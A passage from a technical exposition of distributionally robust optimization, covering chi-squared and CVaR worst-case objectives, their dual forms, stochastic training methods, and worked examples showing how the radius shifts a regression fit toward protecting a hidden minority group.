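A shortcut gives the same number. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that the chi-squared worst case equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations, provided no loss lies more than $1/\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations below the mean. Here that is $2+0.2\times 3=2.6$. (They write the radius as $\rho/n$, so their $\rho$ for this case would be 0.2.)

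The hard case would get the same 0.16 if its loss were 1,001 instead of 11. When all the other losses are equal, the size of the gap affects the worst-case mean but not the weights, which depend on the share of cases with the high loss. If 100 cases in 1,000 had a loss of 11, their combined probability would also rise from 10% to 16%. A single hard case among 1,000 could rise only from 0.1% to about 0.7%. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) derives a looser cap of $(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}\,n^{1/k-1}$ on any case's probability, which holds for any pattern of losses and any power. For $k$ above 1, this cap shrinks to zero as the data grow.

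### The dual form and its threshold

Searching over $n$ weights for every candidate model would be slow, but the search reduces to one number. Define

$$c_k(\rho)=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

and write $(u)_+$ for $u$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. For $k>1$, the worst case is then

$$\mathcal{R}_k(\theta;P)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{c_k(\rho)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\}$$

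This is the dual form. Duchi and Namkoong derive it from a more general duality result by solving for one of two auxiliary variables. One half of the argument is short. Take any number $\eta$ and any allowed ratios $L$. Since $L$ averages one,

$$\mathbb{E}[L\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[L(\ell-\eta)]\le\eta+\mathbb{E}[L(\ell-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\big(\mathbb{E}[L^k]\big)^{1/k}\big(\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*}$$

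The first inequality comes from dropping negative terms, and the second is Hölder's inequality. Because $L$ has mean one, the divergence constraint simplifies to $(\mathbb{E}[L^k])^{1/k}\le c_k(\rho)$. Every choice of $\eta$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and by duality the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case.

The worst-case weights are those for which both inequalities hold with equality. Equality in the first requires zero weight on every case whose loss $\ell$ is below $\eta$. Equality in the second requires the weights on the remaining cases to be proportional to $(\ell-\eta)^{1/(k-1)}$. With the chi-squared divergence, each of these weights is proportional to the amount by which the case's loss exceeds $\eta$.

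In the ten-case example, the best threshold is $\eta=-13$. The excess is 14 for each easy case and 24 for the hard one, and the ratio $24/14$ matches the ratio of their weights, 0.16 for the hard case to 0.093 for each easy one. The dual form gives $\sqrt{1.04}\times\sqrt{234}-13=2.6$, as before. The threshold is below every loss, so every case keeps some weight, which is typical when the radius is small.

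With a larger radius, the threshold can rise above some of the losses. Suppose the ten losses are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the radius is about 0.72, which puts the threshold at 5. Cases with losses of 5 or less get no weight, and those with losses from 6 to 10 get weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The worst-case mean is 8.67, compared with an ordinary mean of 5.5. Lowering the loss of 3 to zero or raising it to 4 would not change the robust objective. Fitting can therefore reduce accuracy on cases that the model already predicts well, without affecting the objective, until their losses reach the threshold.

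The power $k$ controls how steeply the weight rises above the threshold.

| Power $k$ | Weight above the threshold is proportional to | Doubling the excess multiplies the weight by | Moment of the loss that must be finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $(\ell-\eta)^2$ | 4 | 3 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | $\ell-\eta$ | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | $(\ell-\eta)^{1/3}$ | 1.26 | 4/3 |
| Infinite (CVaR) | a constant | 1 | 1 |

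The last column matters for squared error because the second moment of the loss is then the fourth moment of the prediction error. At $k=1$, the Kullback-Leibler case, the weights grow exponentially with the loss, and the population worst case is finite only if the loss has a finite moment generating function. Squared error fails that condition when the noise is even moderately heavier-tailed than normal. The estimate from any finite sample would still be finite, but it would not converge as the sample grew.

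### Why the problem stays convex

If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the worst case is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex in $\theta$ too. The dual form is also jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\eta$, and it replaces the minimisation over a maximisation with a single minimisation that has one extra variable, $\eta$. For small datasets, Duchi and Namkoong solve this problem with a standard convex solver.

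A better prediction never increases the DRO objective, because DRO gives no case a negative weight. The same is not true of the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which the chi-squared worst case can equal. The standard deviation of a convex loss is generally not convex, and minimising this formula directly can favour worse predictions. If a loss is far enough below the mean, lowering it further increases the standard deviation term by more than it reduces the mean. This happens when the loss is more than $1/\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations below the mean, where the formula would need negative weights and no longer equals the worst case. DRO sets those weights to zero instead.

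### CVaR as the loss of the worst subpopulation

The connection with hidden groups is clearest when the only limit on the ratios is $L\le 1/\alpha$. The worst case is then the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$.

If a subgroup $Q$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population $P$, then $P=\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)Q'$, where $Q'$ is the distribution of everyone else. Since $\alpha Q$ can nowhere exceed $P$, the ratio $dQ/dP$ is at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if $dQ/dP$ is at most $1/\alpha$, then $(P-\alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is non-negative and sums to one, so it is a proper distribution and can serve as $Q'$. The distributions with ratios of at most $1/\alpha$ are therefore exactly the subpopulations with a share of at least $\alpha$. The expected loss among them is largest when the cases with the highest losses get the full ratio $1/\alpha$ until the total probability reaches one,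 which gives the average loss over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the population.

The dual form for CVaR, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)=\inf_\eta\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta)_+]+\eta\Big\}$$

The best threshold is the loss that a fraction $\alpha$ of cases exceed. On a sample, CVaR can be computed by sorting the losses and averaging the largest fraction $\alpha$ of them. For the losses $1, 2, \ldots, 10$, the CVaR at level 0.5 is the mean of the top five, which is 8. At level 0.25 it covers two and a half cases, so the third-highest loss gets half weight and the CVaR is $(10+9+0.5\times 8)/2.5=9.2$.

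No group with a share of at least $\alpha$ can have an expected loss above $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. But the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses is usually not a recognisable group. In the running simulation, 10% of cases have a coefficient of 0.1 on $x_2$ instead of 1. If the inputs and noise are normal, the CVaR at level 0.1 under least squares is about 0.69, only slightly above the minority's expected loss of 0.67. About 72% of the cases in that worst tenth belong to the minority. The rest are majority cases with unusually large errors. They displace minority cases whose $x_2$ is close to zero, where the wrong coefficient has little effect.

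### Other divergences as mixtures of CVaRs

A chi-squared or other f-divergence worst case has no single subgroup size attached to it. It does have a representation as a mixture of CVaRs, named after Shigeo Kusuoka:

$$\mathcal{R}_f(\theta;P)=\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}_f}\int_0^1\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)\,d\mu(\alpha)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_f$ is a set of probability distributions over levels, fixed by the divergence and the radius. The reason is that worst-case weights never decrease as the loss increases, and any such weights are a blend of equal weights on the worst case, the worst two cases, the worst three and so on.

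Both examples above decompose this way. With nine losses of 1 and one of 11, the weights of 0.16 on the worst case and 0.093 on each of the others come from spreading $\tfrac{14}{15}$ of the total weight equally over all ten cases and putting the remaining $\tfrac{1}{15}$ on the worst case. The robust objective is therefore $\tfrac{14}{15}$ of the ordinary mean plus $\tfrac{1}{15}$ of the CVaR at level 0.1, which gives $\tfrac{14}{15}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{15}\times 11=2.6$. For losses of 1 to 10 and a threshold of 5, the mixture puts weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 on the CVaRs at levels 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

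With a small chi-squared radius, the estimator mostly minimises the average loss, with a small added term for the worst tail. The mixture of average and tail losses depends on the losses themselves as well as the radius, so a radius does not translate neatly into a subgroup size. Duchi and Namkoong call making that connection precise "challenging". In finance, analysts sometimes avoid the problem by fixing the mixture in advance. *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) chooses portfolios this way, with a separate threshold for each tail level, and the joint optimisation problem is still convex.

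### Reaching the minimax estimator without labels

Minimising an upper limit on every group's loss need not minimise the worst-group loss. In the running simulation, the minimax fit lies halfway between the groups' coefficients and gives each group a loss of 0.21. Its CVaR at level 0.1 is about 0.93, higher than the 0.69 of least squares, because at the halfway fit the majority also produces many large errors, which fall in the worst tenth. CVaR at level 0.1 is lowest about a quarter of the way from the majority's coefficients to the minority's, where the minority's loss is 0.47. Setting $\alpha$ to the minority's true share therefore does not recover the minimax estimator.

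Duchi and Namkoong prove results about the limit as $\alpha$ falls to zero for two kinds of mixture. In the first, which concerns estimating a mean, each of finitely many groups has its own mean $\theta_v$ with standard normal noise around it, and the analyst must choose one $\theta$ for everybody under squared error. At $\alpha=1$ the CVaR estimator is the population mean. As $\alpha\to 0$ it tends to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group means. If three groups have means of 0, 1 and 10 and shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, the estimator moves from 0.95 to 5, which is halfway between the lowest and highest means and does not depend on the shares.

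The second result covers linear regression. In group $v$ the inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_v$, and $y=\theta_v^\top x+\varepsilon$ with normal noise of variance $\sigma_v^2$. The prediction error in the group is then normal with mean zero and variance

$$\tau_v^2(\theta)=(\theta-\theta_v)^\top\Sigma_v(\theta-\theta_v)+\sigma_v^2$$

which is also the group's expected squared error. As $\alpha\to 0$, the CVaR estimator tends to the $\theta$ that minimises the largest $\tau_v^2(\theta)$. That is the minimax estimator, and nothing in the procedure uses group membership.

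The proof uses the fast decay of normal tails. The probability that a squared error in group $v$ exceeds a high threshold $u$ shrinks roughly like $\exp(-u/2\tau_v^2)$. A group's share of the data only multiplies this probability by a constant, so beyond a high enough threshold, nearly all the errors come from the group with the largest error variance, even if that group is small. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, and in the limit the tail contains only that group.

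In the simulation, a fit 40% of the way from the majority's coefficients to the minority's has error variances of about 0.14 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority. Minority cases make up half of all cases with a squared error above 1 and more than 99% of those above 4, so the largest errors identify minority cases even though the records have no group labels.

This result depends most on the assumption that errors are normal in every group, which makes the group with the highest average loss also the group with the heaviest tail. If the majority's noise had heavier tails than the normal distribution, the largest errors would come from the majority, however low its average loss, and lowering $\alpha$ would move the fit towards the majority's own coefficients. The inputs must also be normal, because the shape of the error distribution depends on both the inputs and the noise. Finally,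 each group must follow its own linear model exactly.

The remaining conditions matter mainly when there are infinitely many groups. The noise and input variances must stay between positive limits, the coefficients must be bounded, and the worst-served group's share must be greater than zero. Duchi and Namkoong present both results as stylised, prove them for CVaR, and report that other members of the family behave similarly.

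Both results also concern the whole population. In the simulation, the 40% fit has a squared error above 4 about once in 37,000 cases, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. On a sample of $n$ cases, CVaR at any level of $1/n$ or below is the largest single loss. Lowering $\alpha$ to zero on a sample therefore gives the model that minimizes the largest error on any single record, which differs from minimizing the worst-group loss.

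### Computing the fit

For a given model, finding the worst-case weights takes a one-dimensional search. With the chi-squared divergence the right threshold satisfies

$$\frac{\tfrac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}{\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\big)^2}=1+2\rho$$

The left side never decreases as $\eta$ rises, so the threshold can be found by bisection. The search starts with one threshold that is too low and one that is too high, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the answer. Each test takes one pass over the losses. In the first ten-case example, the target is 1.04. A threshold of $-20$ gives 1.019 and a threshold of 0 gives 3.25. The midpoint, $-10$, gives 1.063, which is too high. The next midpoint, $-15$, gives 1.031, which is too low, and further halvings converge to $-13$.

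The gradient of the robust objective is then the gradient of an ordinary weighted loss,

$$\nabla\mathcal{R}_k(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^*\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

with the worst-case weights $q_i^*$ held fixed. For $k$ between 1 and infinity this is exact as long as the losses are not all equal, because the worst-case weights are then unique. A full-batch method computes all $n$ losses, finds the weights, takes a small step against this gradient and repeats. For squared error, the final coefficients are a weighted least squares fit whose weights come from its own residuals. Refitting completely after each reweighting would be a tempting shortcut, but it can swing back and forth, since a fit to the worst-served cases turns the others into the worst-served ones.

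Duchi and Namkoong use this method for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 cases. On larger datasets, passing over all the data for each step takes a lot of computation. ERM avoids this by estimating the gradient from a few random cases, but that is harder for the robust estimator because each case's weight depends on the losses of all the others.

One way around this is to take random steps on the dual, updating $\theta$ and the auxiliary variables together. This works for CVaR, but slowly when $\alpha$ is small, because most sampled cases fall below the threshold and contribute nothing to the gradient for $\theta$. For a chi-squared constraint, the general dual has a multiplier in a denominator, and *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) explains that the steps become unstable as that multiplier approaches zero. Namkoong and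 Duchi (2016) instead alternate random steps in the coefficients with random steps in the weights, which *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes as a form of mirror descent. The method's guarantee is good for a radius of about $1/n$ but worse than that of the full-batch method for a radius of about one, and protecting a subgroup requires a radius that does not shrink with $n$.

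A simpler method is to draw a small random batch, find the worst-case weights within it and take a step with those weights. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) analyse this method in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Its estimate of the worst-case loss is biased. On average, the worst-case loss within a batch is never higher than in the full data, and it is usually lower, because each batch gets its own best threshold. With a batch of one, the single case carries all the weight, so the method reduces to ERM. With nine losses of 1 and one of 11, the CVaR at level 0.1 is 11, but batches of ten drawn with replacement miss the hard case 35% of the time, so their worst-case losses average only about 7.5.

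Levy and colleagues prove that the bias for CVaR shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is now the batch size. They also construct an estimator that removes most of the bias with little extra computation by using mostly small batches, with an occasional large one as a correction. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best CVaR with this estimator takes on the order of $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, however large the dataset, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For the chi-squared constraint, their upper bound on the number of evaluations is of order $\rho/\epsilon^3$, and the known lower bound is of order $\rho/\epsilon^2$. These guarantees assume bounded losses with bounded gradients, which squared error satisfies only if the data and the coefficients are bounded.

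The experiments used two image classification tasks, with linear classifiers trained on features from existing neural networks. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. To come within 2% of the best objective value, the full-batch method needed 27 to 36 times as much work as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. For the version that penalises the chi-squared distance instead of capping it, batches of 5,000 cut the running time from 380 minutes to 16.5 on ImageNet and from 37 minutes to 4.4 on the digits.

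The bias in the batch objective mattered less than the theory allows. Batches of more than ten examples came close to the full-data solution in every case except the chi-squared constraint on the digits. Levy and colleagues found that the batch objective was too low by about the predicted amount, but that the coefficients minimising it were still close to the right ones. The estimator with the better guarantee converged more slowly in practice because its gradients were noisier.

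Later work has concentrated on the penalised version. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) introduces Prospect, a random-step method that finds the worst-case weights through the dual. *Drago* (2024) studies objectives with a penalty on the weights and a quadratic penalty on the coefficients. If the loss is also smooth, the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required, so each additional correct digit takes about as many steps as the one before.

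## How the radius moves the fit from average to worst case

The useful radii lie between zero, where the robust estimator is ordinary least squares, and very large values, where only the largest errors affect it. How far a given radius moves the fit depends on how the losses are distributed, and this is easy to calculate in the two-group example. As before, the minority makes up 10% of the population and the inputs are normal. The fit lies a fraction $t$ of the way from the majority's coefficients to the minority's, with $t=0.1$ for least squares and $t=0.5$ for the minimax fit. The calculations ignore noise and give losses in units of $D^2$, the squared distance between the two groups' coefficients.

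### A small radius penalises spread

Take $n$ cases with losses $\ell_i$, mean $\bar\ell$ and standard deviation $s$, and write each weight as $q_i=1/n+u_i$. The changes $u_i$ sum to zero, so the reweighted mean is

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

With the chi-squared divergence, a radius of $\rho$ means that $\sum_i u_i^2$ can be at most $2\rho/n$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the last sum to $\sqrt{2\rho/n}\times\sqrt{n s^2}$, which is $\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$. The sum reaches this limit when each change is proportional to the loss's distance from the mean:

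$$q_i=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right)$$

If none of these weights is negative, the worst case is exactly $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$, the shortcut used in the previous section. If some are negative, the formula overestimates it. Duchi and Namkoong, who give this derivation, prove that the excess is at most $2M\rho$, where $M$ is the range of the losses.

With squared error, the formula holds over a wide range of radii. The smallest loss in a large sample is close to zero, so the weights stay non-negative as long as $\sqrt{2\rho}$ is no larger than the ratio of the losses' standard deviation to their mean. That ratio is $\sqrt2$ for normal errors and higher when groups have different error variances. In the two-group example, the formula is therefore exact for every fit up to a radius of 1.

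The penalty on spread moves the fit as soon as the radius is above zero, because near least squares the average loss is almost flat while the standard deviation of the losses falls steadily as $t$ rises. For a small radius, $t$ increases by about $0.7\sqrt\rho$, which raises the average loss by about $0.5\rho$ and lowers the minority's loss by about $1.3\sqrt\rho$. Quadrupling a small radius therefore roughly doubles the drop in the minority's loss and quadruples the rise in the average. At a radius of 0.01, the minority's loss falls from 0.81 to 0.70 and the average rises from 0.090 to 0.094.

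### Spread and minority loss are different things

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the penalty as a quantity worth measuring in its own right. They call it worst-case sensitivity and define it as the rate at which the worst-case loss of a fixed model rises when the radius first increases from zero:

$$S(\theta)=\lim_{\rho\downarrow0}\frac{\mathcal{R}_f(\theta;P)-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;x,y)]}{g(\rho)}$$

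The function $g$ scales the rate so that the limit is finite. For the chi-squared, Kullback-Leibler and other smooth divergences, $g(\rho)=\sqrt\rho$ and the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. Other uncertainty sets give other measures of spread, most of which the same three researchers derived in an earlier paper, *Worst-Case Sensitivity* (2020).

| Uncertainty set | What a small radius penalises |
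|---|---|
| Smooth f-divergence | Standard deviation of the losses |
| Total variation (sum of absolute changes in weight) | Half the gap between the largest and smallest loss |
| CVaR with a level just below 1 | Mean loss minus the smallest loss |
| Mostly the mean, with a little CVaR at a fixed level | CVaR minus the mean |
| Wasserstein ball | The fastest rate at which the loss can rise as a data point moves |

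For a small radius, the DRO problem approximately amounts to choosing $\theta$ to minimise the average loss plus $g(\rho)$ times the sensitivity. A larger radius gives sensitivity more weight. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that the solutions for different radii trace a nearly Pareto-optimal frontier, meaning that for each solution, almost no alternative has both a lower average loss and a lower sensitivity. The frontier is only nearly optimal because the approximation leaves out a remainder, which grows with the radius. The remainder is zero where the standard-deviation formula is exact, as in the two-group example up to a radius of 1.

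Like the frontier for minority loss, this one has average loss on one axis, but the other axis is the standard deviation of the losses. The standard deviation is the same whether the large losses all belong to one group or fall on people at random. Reducing it often helps a badly served minority, because that minority contributes many of the large losses, but the two goals eventually conflict. In the two-group example, the standard deviation falls from 0.43 at least squares to 0.27 at about $t=0.35$. Moving from there to the minimax fit worsens both measures, raising the standard deviation to 0.35 and the average loss from 0.15 to 0.25, even though it lowers the minority's loss from 0.42 to 0.25.

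Different uncertainty sets can move the solution in opposite directions. Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. Each item costs 2 and sells for 10, leftovers are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs a further 4. They draw 100 demands from a mixture of a low-demand type, with probability 90% and mean 10, and a high-demand type, with probability 10% and mean 100. Minimising average cost leads to an order of 24 items. A chi-squared set with radius 1.7 raises the order to 44, which limits the losses when demand is high. A CVaR set with a level of about 0.69 lowers it to 18. This smaller order narrows the low end of the cost distribution but lengthens the high end, so it is less robust by the chi-squared measure than the order of 24.

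The shop also loses a lot of expected profit for a modest reduction in sensitivity. At a chi-squared radius of 0.114, sensitivity falls from 211 to 190 while expected profit drops from 13.2 to 10.3. The average is flat near ERM, so the first small increases in radius barely worsen it, but how quickly it worsens after that depends on the problem.

For a CVaR level slightly below 1, the penalty in the table is the mean loss minus the smallest loss. With squared error, some case nearly always has a loss close to zero, so this penalty is almost the same as the mean loss, which least squares already minimises, and the fit hardly changes. In the two-group example, lowering the level to 0.5, which ignores the better-predicted half of the cases, moves the fit only from 0.10 to about 0.11. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.5 allows every reweighting that this CVaR level allows, and many others, and moves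 the fit to 0.30.

### Translating a radius into a group share

A radius is easier to interpret as a change in the size of a group. Suppose a reweighting raises a group's share from $p$ to $q$ and treats all its members alike. Each member's weight is multiplied by $q/p$ and everyone else's by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The chi-squared distance is then

$$\rho=\tfrac12\left[p\left(\frac qp-1\right)^2+(1-p)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

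Raising a group's share from 10% to 50% requires a radius of at least 0.89, and raising it to 100% requires at least 4.5. These minimums assume even weights within each group, since uneven weights would increase the divergence.

Hashimoto and colleagues give a simpler rule for covering a group with share $\alpha$, which sets the radius to $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ on their scale without the factor of one half. For a 10% group, the rule gives a radius of 81, while the exact distance on the same scale is 9. The rule covers any group that makes up at most half the population, but for a small group the ball is much larger than necessary.

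If a reweighting could change only the group shares, the radius would determine the fit through a short formula. Least squares on a population with minority share $q$ gives $t=q$. The worst case raises the minority's share as far as the radius allows until the two groups have equal losses at $t=0.5$, and beyond that point a larger radius makes no difference. So

$$t=\min\left(0.5,\;p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\right)$$

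and a radius of 0.89 would be enough to reach the minimax fit. But a reweighting can change the shares alone only if the data record who is in each group. With hidden groups, the worst case puts weight on any case with a large loss. The next table compares the two situations.

| Radius ($\rho$) | Fit if only shares change | Fit with hidden groups | Minority's share of the weight, hidden groups | Minority loss, hidden groups | Average loss, hidden groups |
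|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 12% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 17% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 26% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 41% | 0.42 | 0.15 |

At small radii, the fit moves slightly further when the groups are hidden than when they are known, although the minority receives less of the total weight. Within the minority, the cases that gain the most weight have extreme values of the input whose coefficient differs between the groups. These cases have the largest errors and the most influence on that coefficient. At a radius of 0.1, the minority has only 17% of the weight but moves the fit a quarter of the way.

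At larger radii, the majority's large errors limit how far the fit moves towards minimax. As $t$ rises, predictions for the majority get worse, and majority cases with extreme inputs begin to have larger losses than typical minority cases. At $t=0.35$, a majority case whose input is two standard deviations from the mean has a loss of 0.49, above the minority's average of 0.42. Such cases receive a growing share of the weight and pull the fit back towards the majority's coefficients. Even at a radius of 4.5, which is large enough to put all the weight on the minority, the fit covers less than two thirds of the distance from least squares to minimax. Reaching $t=0.4$ requires a radius of more than 20.

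A radius of 4.5 therefore bounds the loss of any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, but the fit also depends on how many large errors the other groups produce.

### The same calculation for CVaR

CVaR needs no radius because its level $\alpha$ is a population share. The fit doesn't follow directly from the level, but one equation links the two.

At a given fit, the prediction errors are normal in each group, with standard deviations $s_{\text{min}}$ and $s_{\text{maj}}$. Let $c$ be the cutoff such that a fraction $\alpha$ of the population has an error larger than $c$ in absolute value. Only those cases affect the CVaR objective. For a standard normal variable $Z$, define

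$$m(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z^2;\,|Z|>a\big]=2\big[a\,\varphi(a)+1-\Phi(a)\big]$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and distribution function. This is the part of the variance that comes from values beyond $a$. A small increase in $t$ raises the majority's contribution to the objective in proportion to $(1-p)\,t\,m(c/s_{\text{maj}})$ and lowers the minority's in proportion to $p\,(1-t)\,m(c/s_{\text{min}})$. At the best fit the two effects cancel, so

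$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m(c/s_{\text{min}})}{m(c/s_{\text{maj}})}$$

When $c=0$, every case counts, both values of $m$ are 1, and the equation gives $t=p$, the least squares fit. As the cutoff $c$ rises, the majority's $m$ shrinks faster than the minority's because the majority has fewer large errors, so $t$ increases. The equation also holds with normal noise if the standard deviations include that noise.

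For $t=0.25$, the solution is a cutoff of $0.47D$. The error standard deviations are $0.75D$ in the minority and $0.25D$ in the majority, so the cutoff is 0.63 standard deviations for the minority and 1.89 for the majority. The corresponding values of $m$ are 0.94 and 0.31, a ratio of 3. Multiplying this ratio by $p/(1-p)=1/9$ gives $1/3$, which equals $0.25/0.75$ as required. About 53% of the minority and 5.9% of the majority have errors beyond the cutoff. Together they make up 10.6% of the population, so $\alpha=0.106$. The same calculation gives the following levels for other fits.

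| CVaR level ($\alpha$) | Fit ($t$) | Minority's share of the worst-off fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 33% |
| 0.157 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 0.106 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.069 | 0.30 | 53% |
| 0.012 | 0.40 | 55% |

When the level equals the minority's true share of 0.1, the fit is about 0.26, which is only two fifths of the way from least squares to minimax.

Stopping at 0.26 may be reasonable, because that fit achieves nearly half of the minimax fit's reduction in the minority's loss with about 15% of the minimax fit's increase in average loss. Getting the rest of the reduction requires a level far below the minority's share. The last part is the hardest to get, since moving the fit from 0.3 to 0.4 means cutting the level from about 7% of the population to about 1%.

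### What the power of the divergence changes

The power $k$ in the Cressie-Read family also affects how far the fit moves, except when the radius is very small. In the formula of Gotoh and colleagues, the sensitivity depends on a smooth divergence only through its curvature at a ratio of 1, $f''(1)$, which equals 1 for every $k$. All members of the family therefore start with the same penalty of $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations.

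The differences appear when the weights become very uneven. The table gives the radius needed to raise the share of a 10% group, calculated from the definition of each divergence.

| Power ($k$) | 10% to 20% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 0.056 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 5.1 | 83 |

Doubling the group's share requires a radius about twice as large at $k=4$ as at $k=1.5$, and giving the group all the weight requires one nearly thirty times as large. The same $\rho$ therefore protects a rare group much less when $k$ is large. Duchi and Namkoong likewise note that lowering $k$ enlarges the uncertainty set and makes the estimator more conservative, much as raising $\rho$ does.

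They test this in a simulated classification problem with five inputs and 100 training cases. A linear rule determines the labels, each of which then has a 10% chance of being flipped. They hold the radius at 0.5, fit models with $k$ equal to 1.5, 2 and 4, and evaluate them on data for which the true rule has been rotated by increasing amounts. Without rotation, ERM has the lowest average loss and $k=1.5$ the highest. Under large rotations the order reverses. The result matches the theory, but it probably overstates how well the method handles change in general. A model with smaller coefficients makes less confident predictions, so the loss used in this experiment penalizes its errors less, whatever their cause.

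The power and the radius are not interchangeable. A small $k$ puts much more of the weight on the largest errors, so two settings that move the fit equally far in the two-group example can make it much more or less sensitive to a few unusual records.

### When the weight collapses on the hardest cases

A large enough radius lets the worst-case weights ignore everyone except the cases with the highest loss. Duchi and Namkoong calculate when this happens for a loss with only two values. If the share of cases with the higher value is at least

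$$\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{-1/(k-1)}$$

they can take all the weight, and the worst case equals the higher loss. For the chi-squared divergence the threshold is $1/(1+2\rho)$. It is one half at a radius of 0.5 and one tenth at 4.5, in line with the conversion from radius to share.

The smallest possible share in a sample of $n$ cases is $1/n$. Once the chi-squared radius reaches $(n-1)/2$, which is 499.5 for 1,000 cases, a single case can take all the weight. The robust objective is then the largest loss in the sample, as it is for CVaR at a level of $1/n$, and increasing the radius further has no effect.

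The minimax limit from the previous section applies to the whole population. An estimate from a sample approaches it only if the radius grows slowly enough, relative to the sample size, that many cases keep some weight. Choosing the largest possible radius therefore doesn't give the minimax estimator in practice.

### Three simulated regressions

Duchi and Namkoong vary the radius and the power in three simulated regressions with known answers, all with standard normal inputs and noise with variance 0.01. They show the results as graphs, so the losses below are large-sample calculations from their set-ups, not numbers they report.

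The first is the simulation from earlier in which the slope on one of five inputs is steeper in the 5% of cases where that input is largest. The researchers train on 2,000 cases with powers $k$ of 1.5, 2 and 4 and radii from 0.001 to 4.5. As the radius grows, the 90th percentile of the loss falls and the average loss rises slightly. None of these settings could put all the weight on the rare cases, which would take a radius of 9.5 at $k=2$ and 4.6 even at $k=1.5$.

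The fully robust (minimax) fit adds 0.70 to the common slope, which makes the loss, meaning the expected squared error above the noise, about 0.40 for both the rare cases and the rest. The researchers expect this fit to add 0.5, midway between the two cases. That would be correct if the input had the same spread in both, but the rare cases by definition have large inputs, with a mean square of about 4.4 compared with 0.82 for the rest. Least squares adds about 0.22 and leaves the rare cases with a loss of about 2.7. Adding 0.5 reduces this to 1.1, which is still five times the loss for the rest. The average loss is 0.17 for least squares, 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.40 for the minimax fit, so the midpoint achieves most of the reduction in rare-case loss with about a third of the increase in average loss.

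The running example comes from the second simulation, which has 1,000 training cases. The preprint misprints both groups' coefficients as $(1,1)$, which would make the groups identical, but the published article has the correct values. The researchers compare the robust fits with ERM and with the maximin estimator, a benchmark that requires group labels. ERM has the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss, maximin has the highest average loss and the lowest minority loss, and the robust fits fall between them. One setting, chosen by a rule that needs no group labels, lowers the minority's loss while raising the average loss only slightly.

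The maximin benchmark makes the available trade-off look wider than it is. In this example the maximin estimator has the minority's own coefficients ($t=1$), which reduces the minority's expected squared error to the noise level of 0.01 but raises the average from 0.083 to about 0.74. Robust fits cannot get close to $t=1$ however large the radius, because in a large population they stop at the minimax fit, $t=0.5$, where the minority's loss is 0.21.

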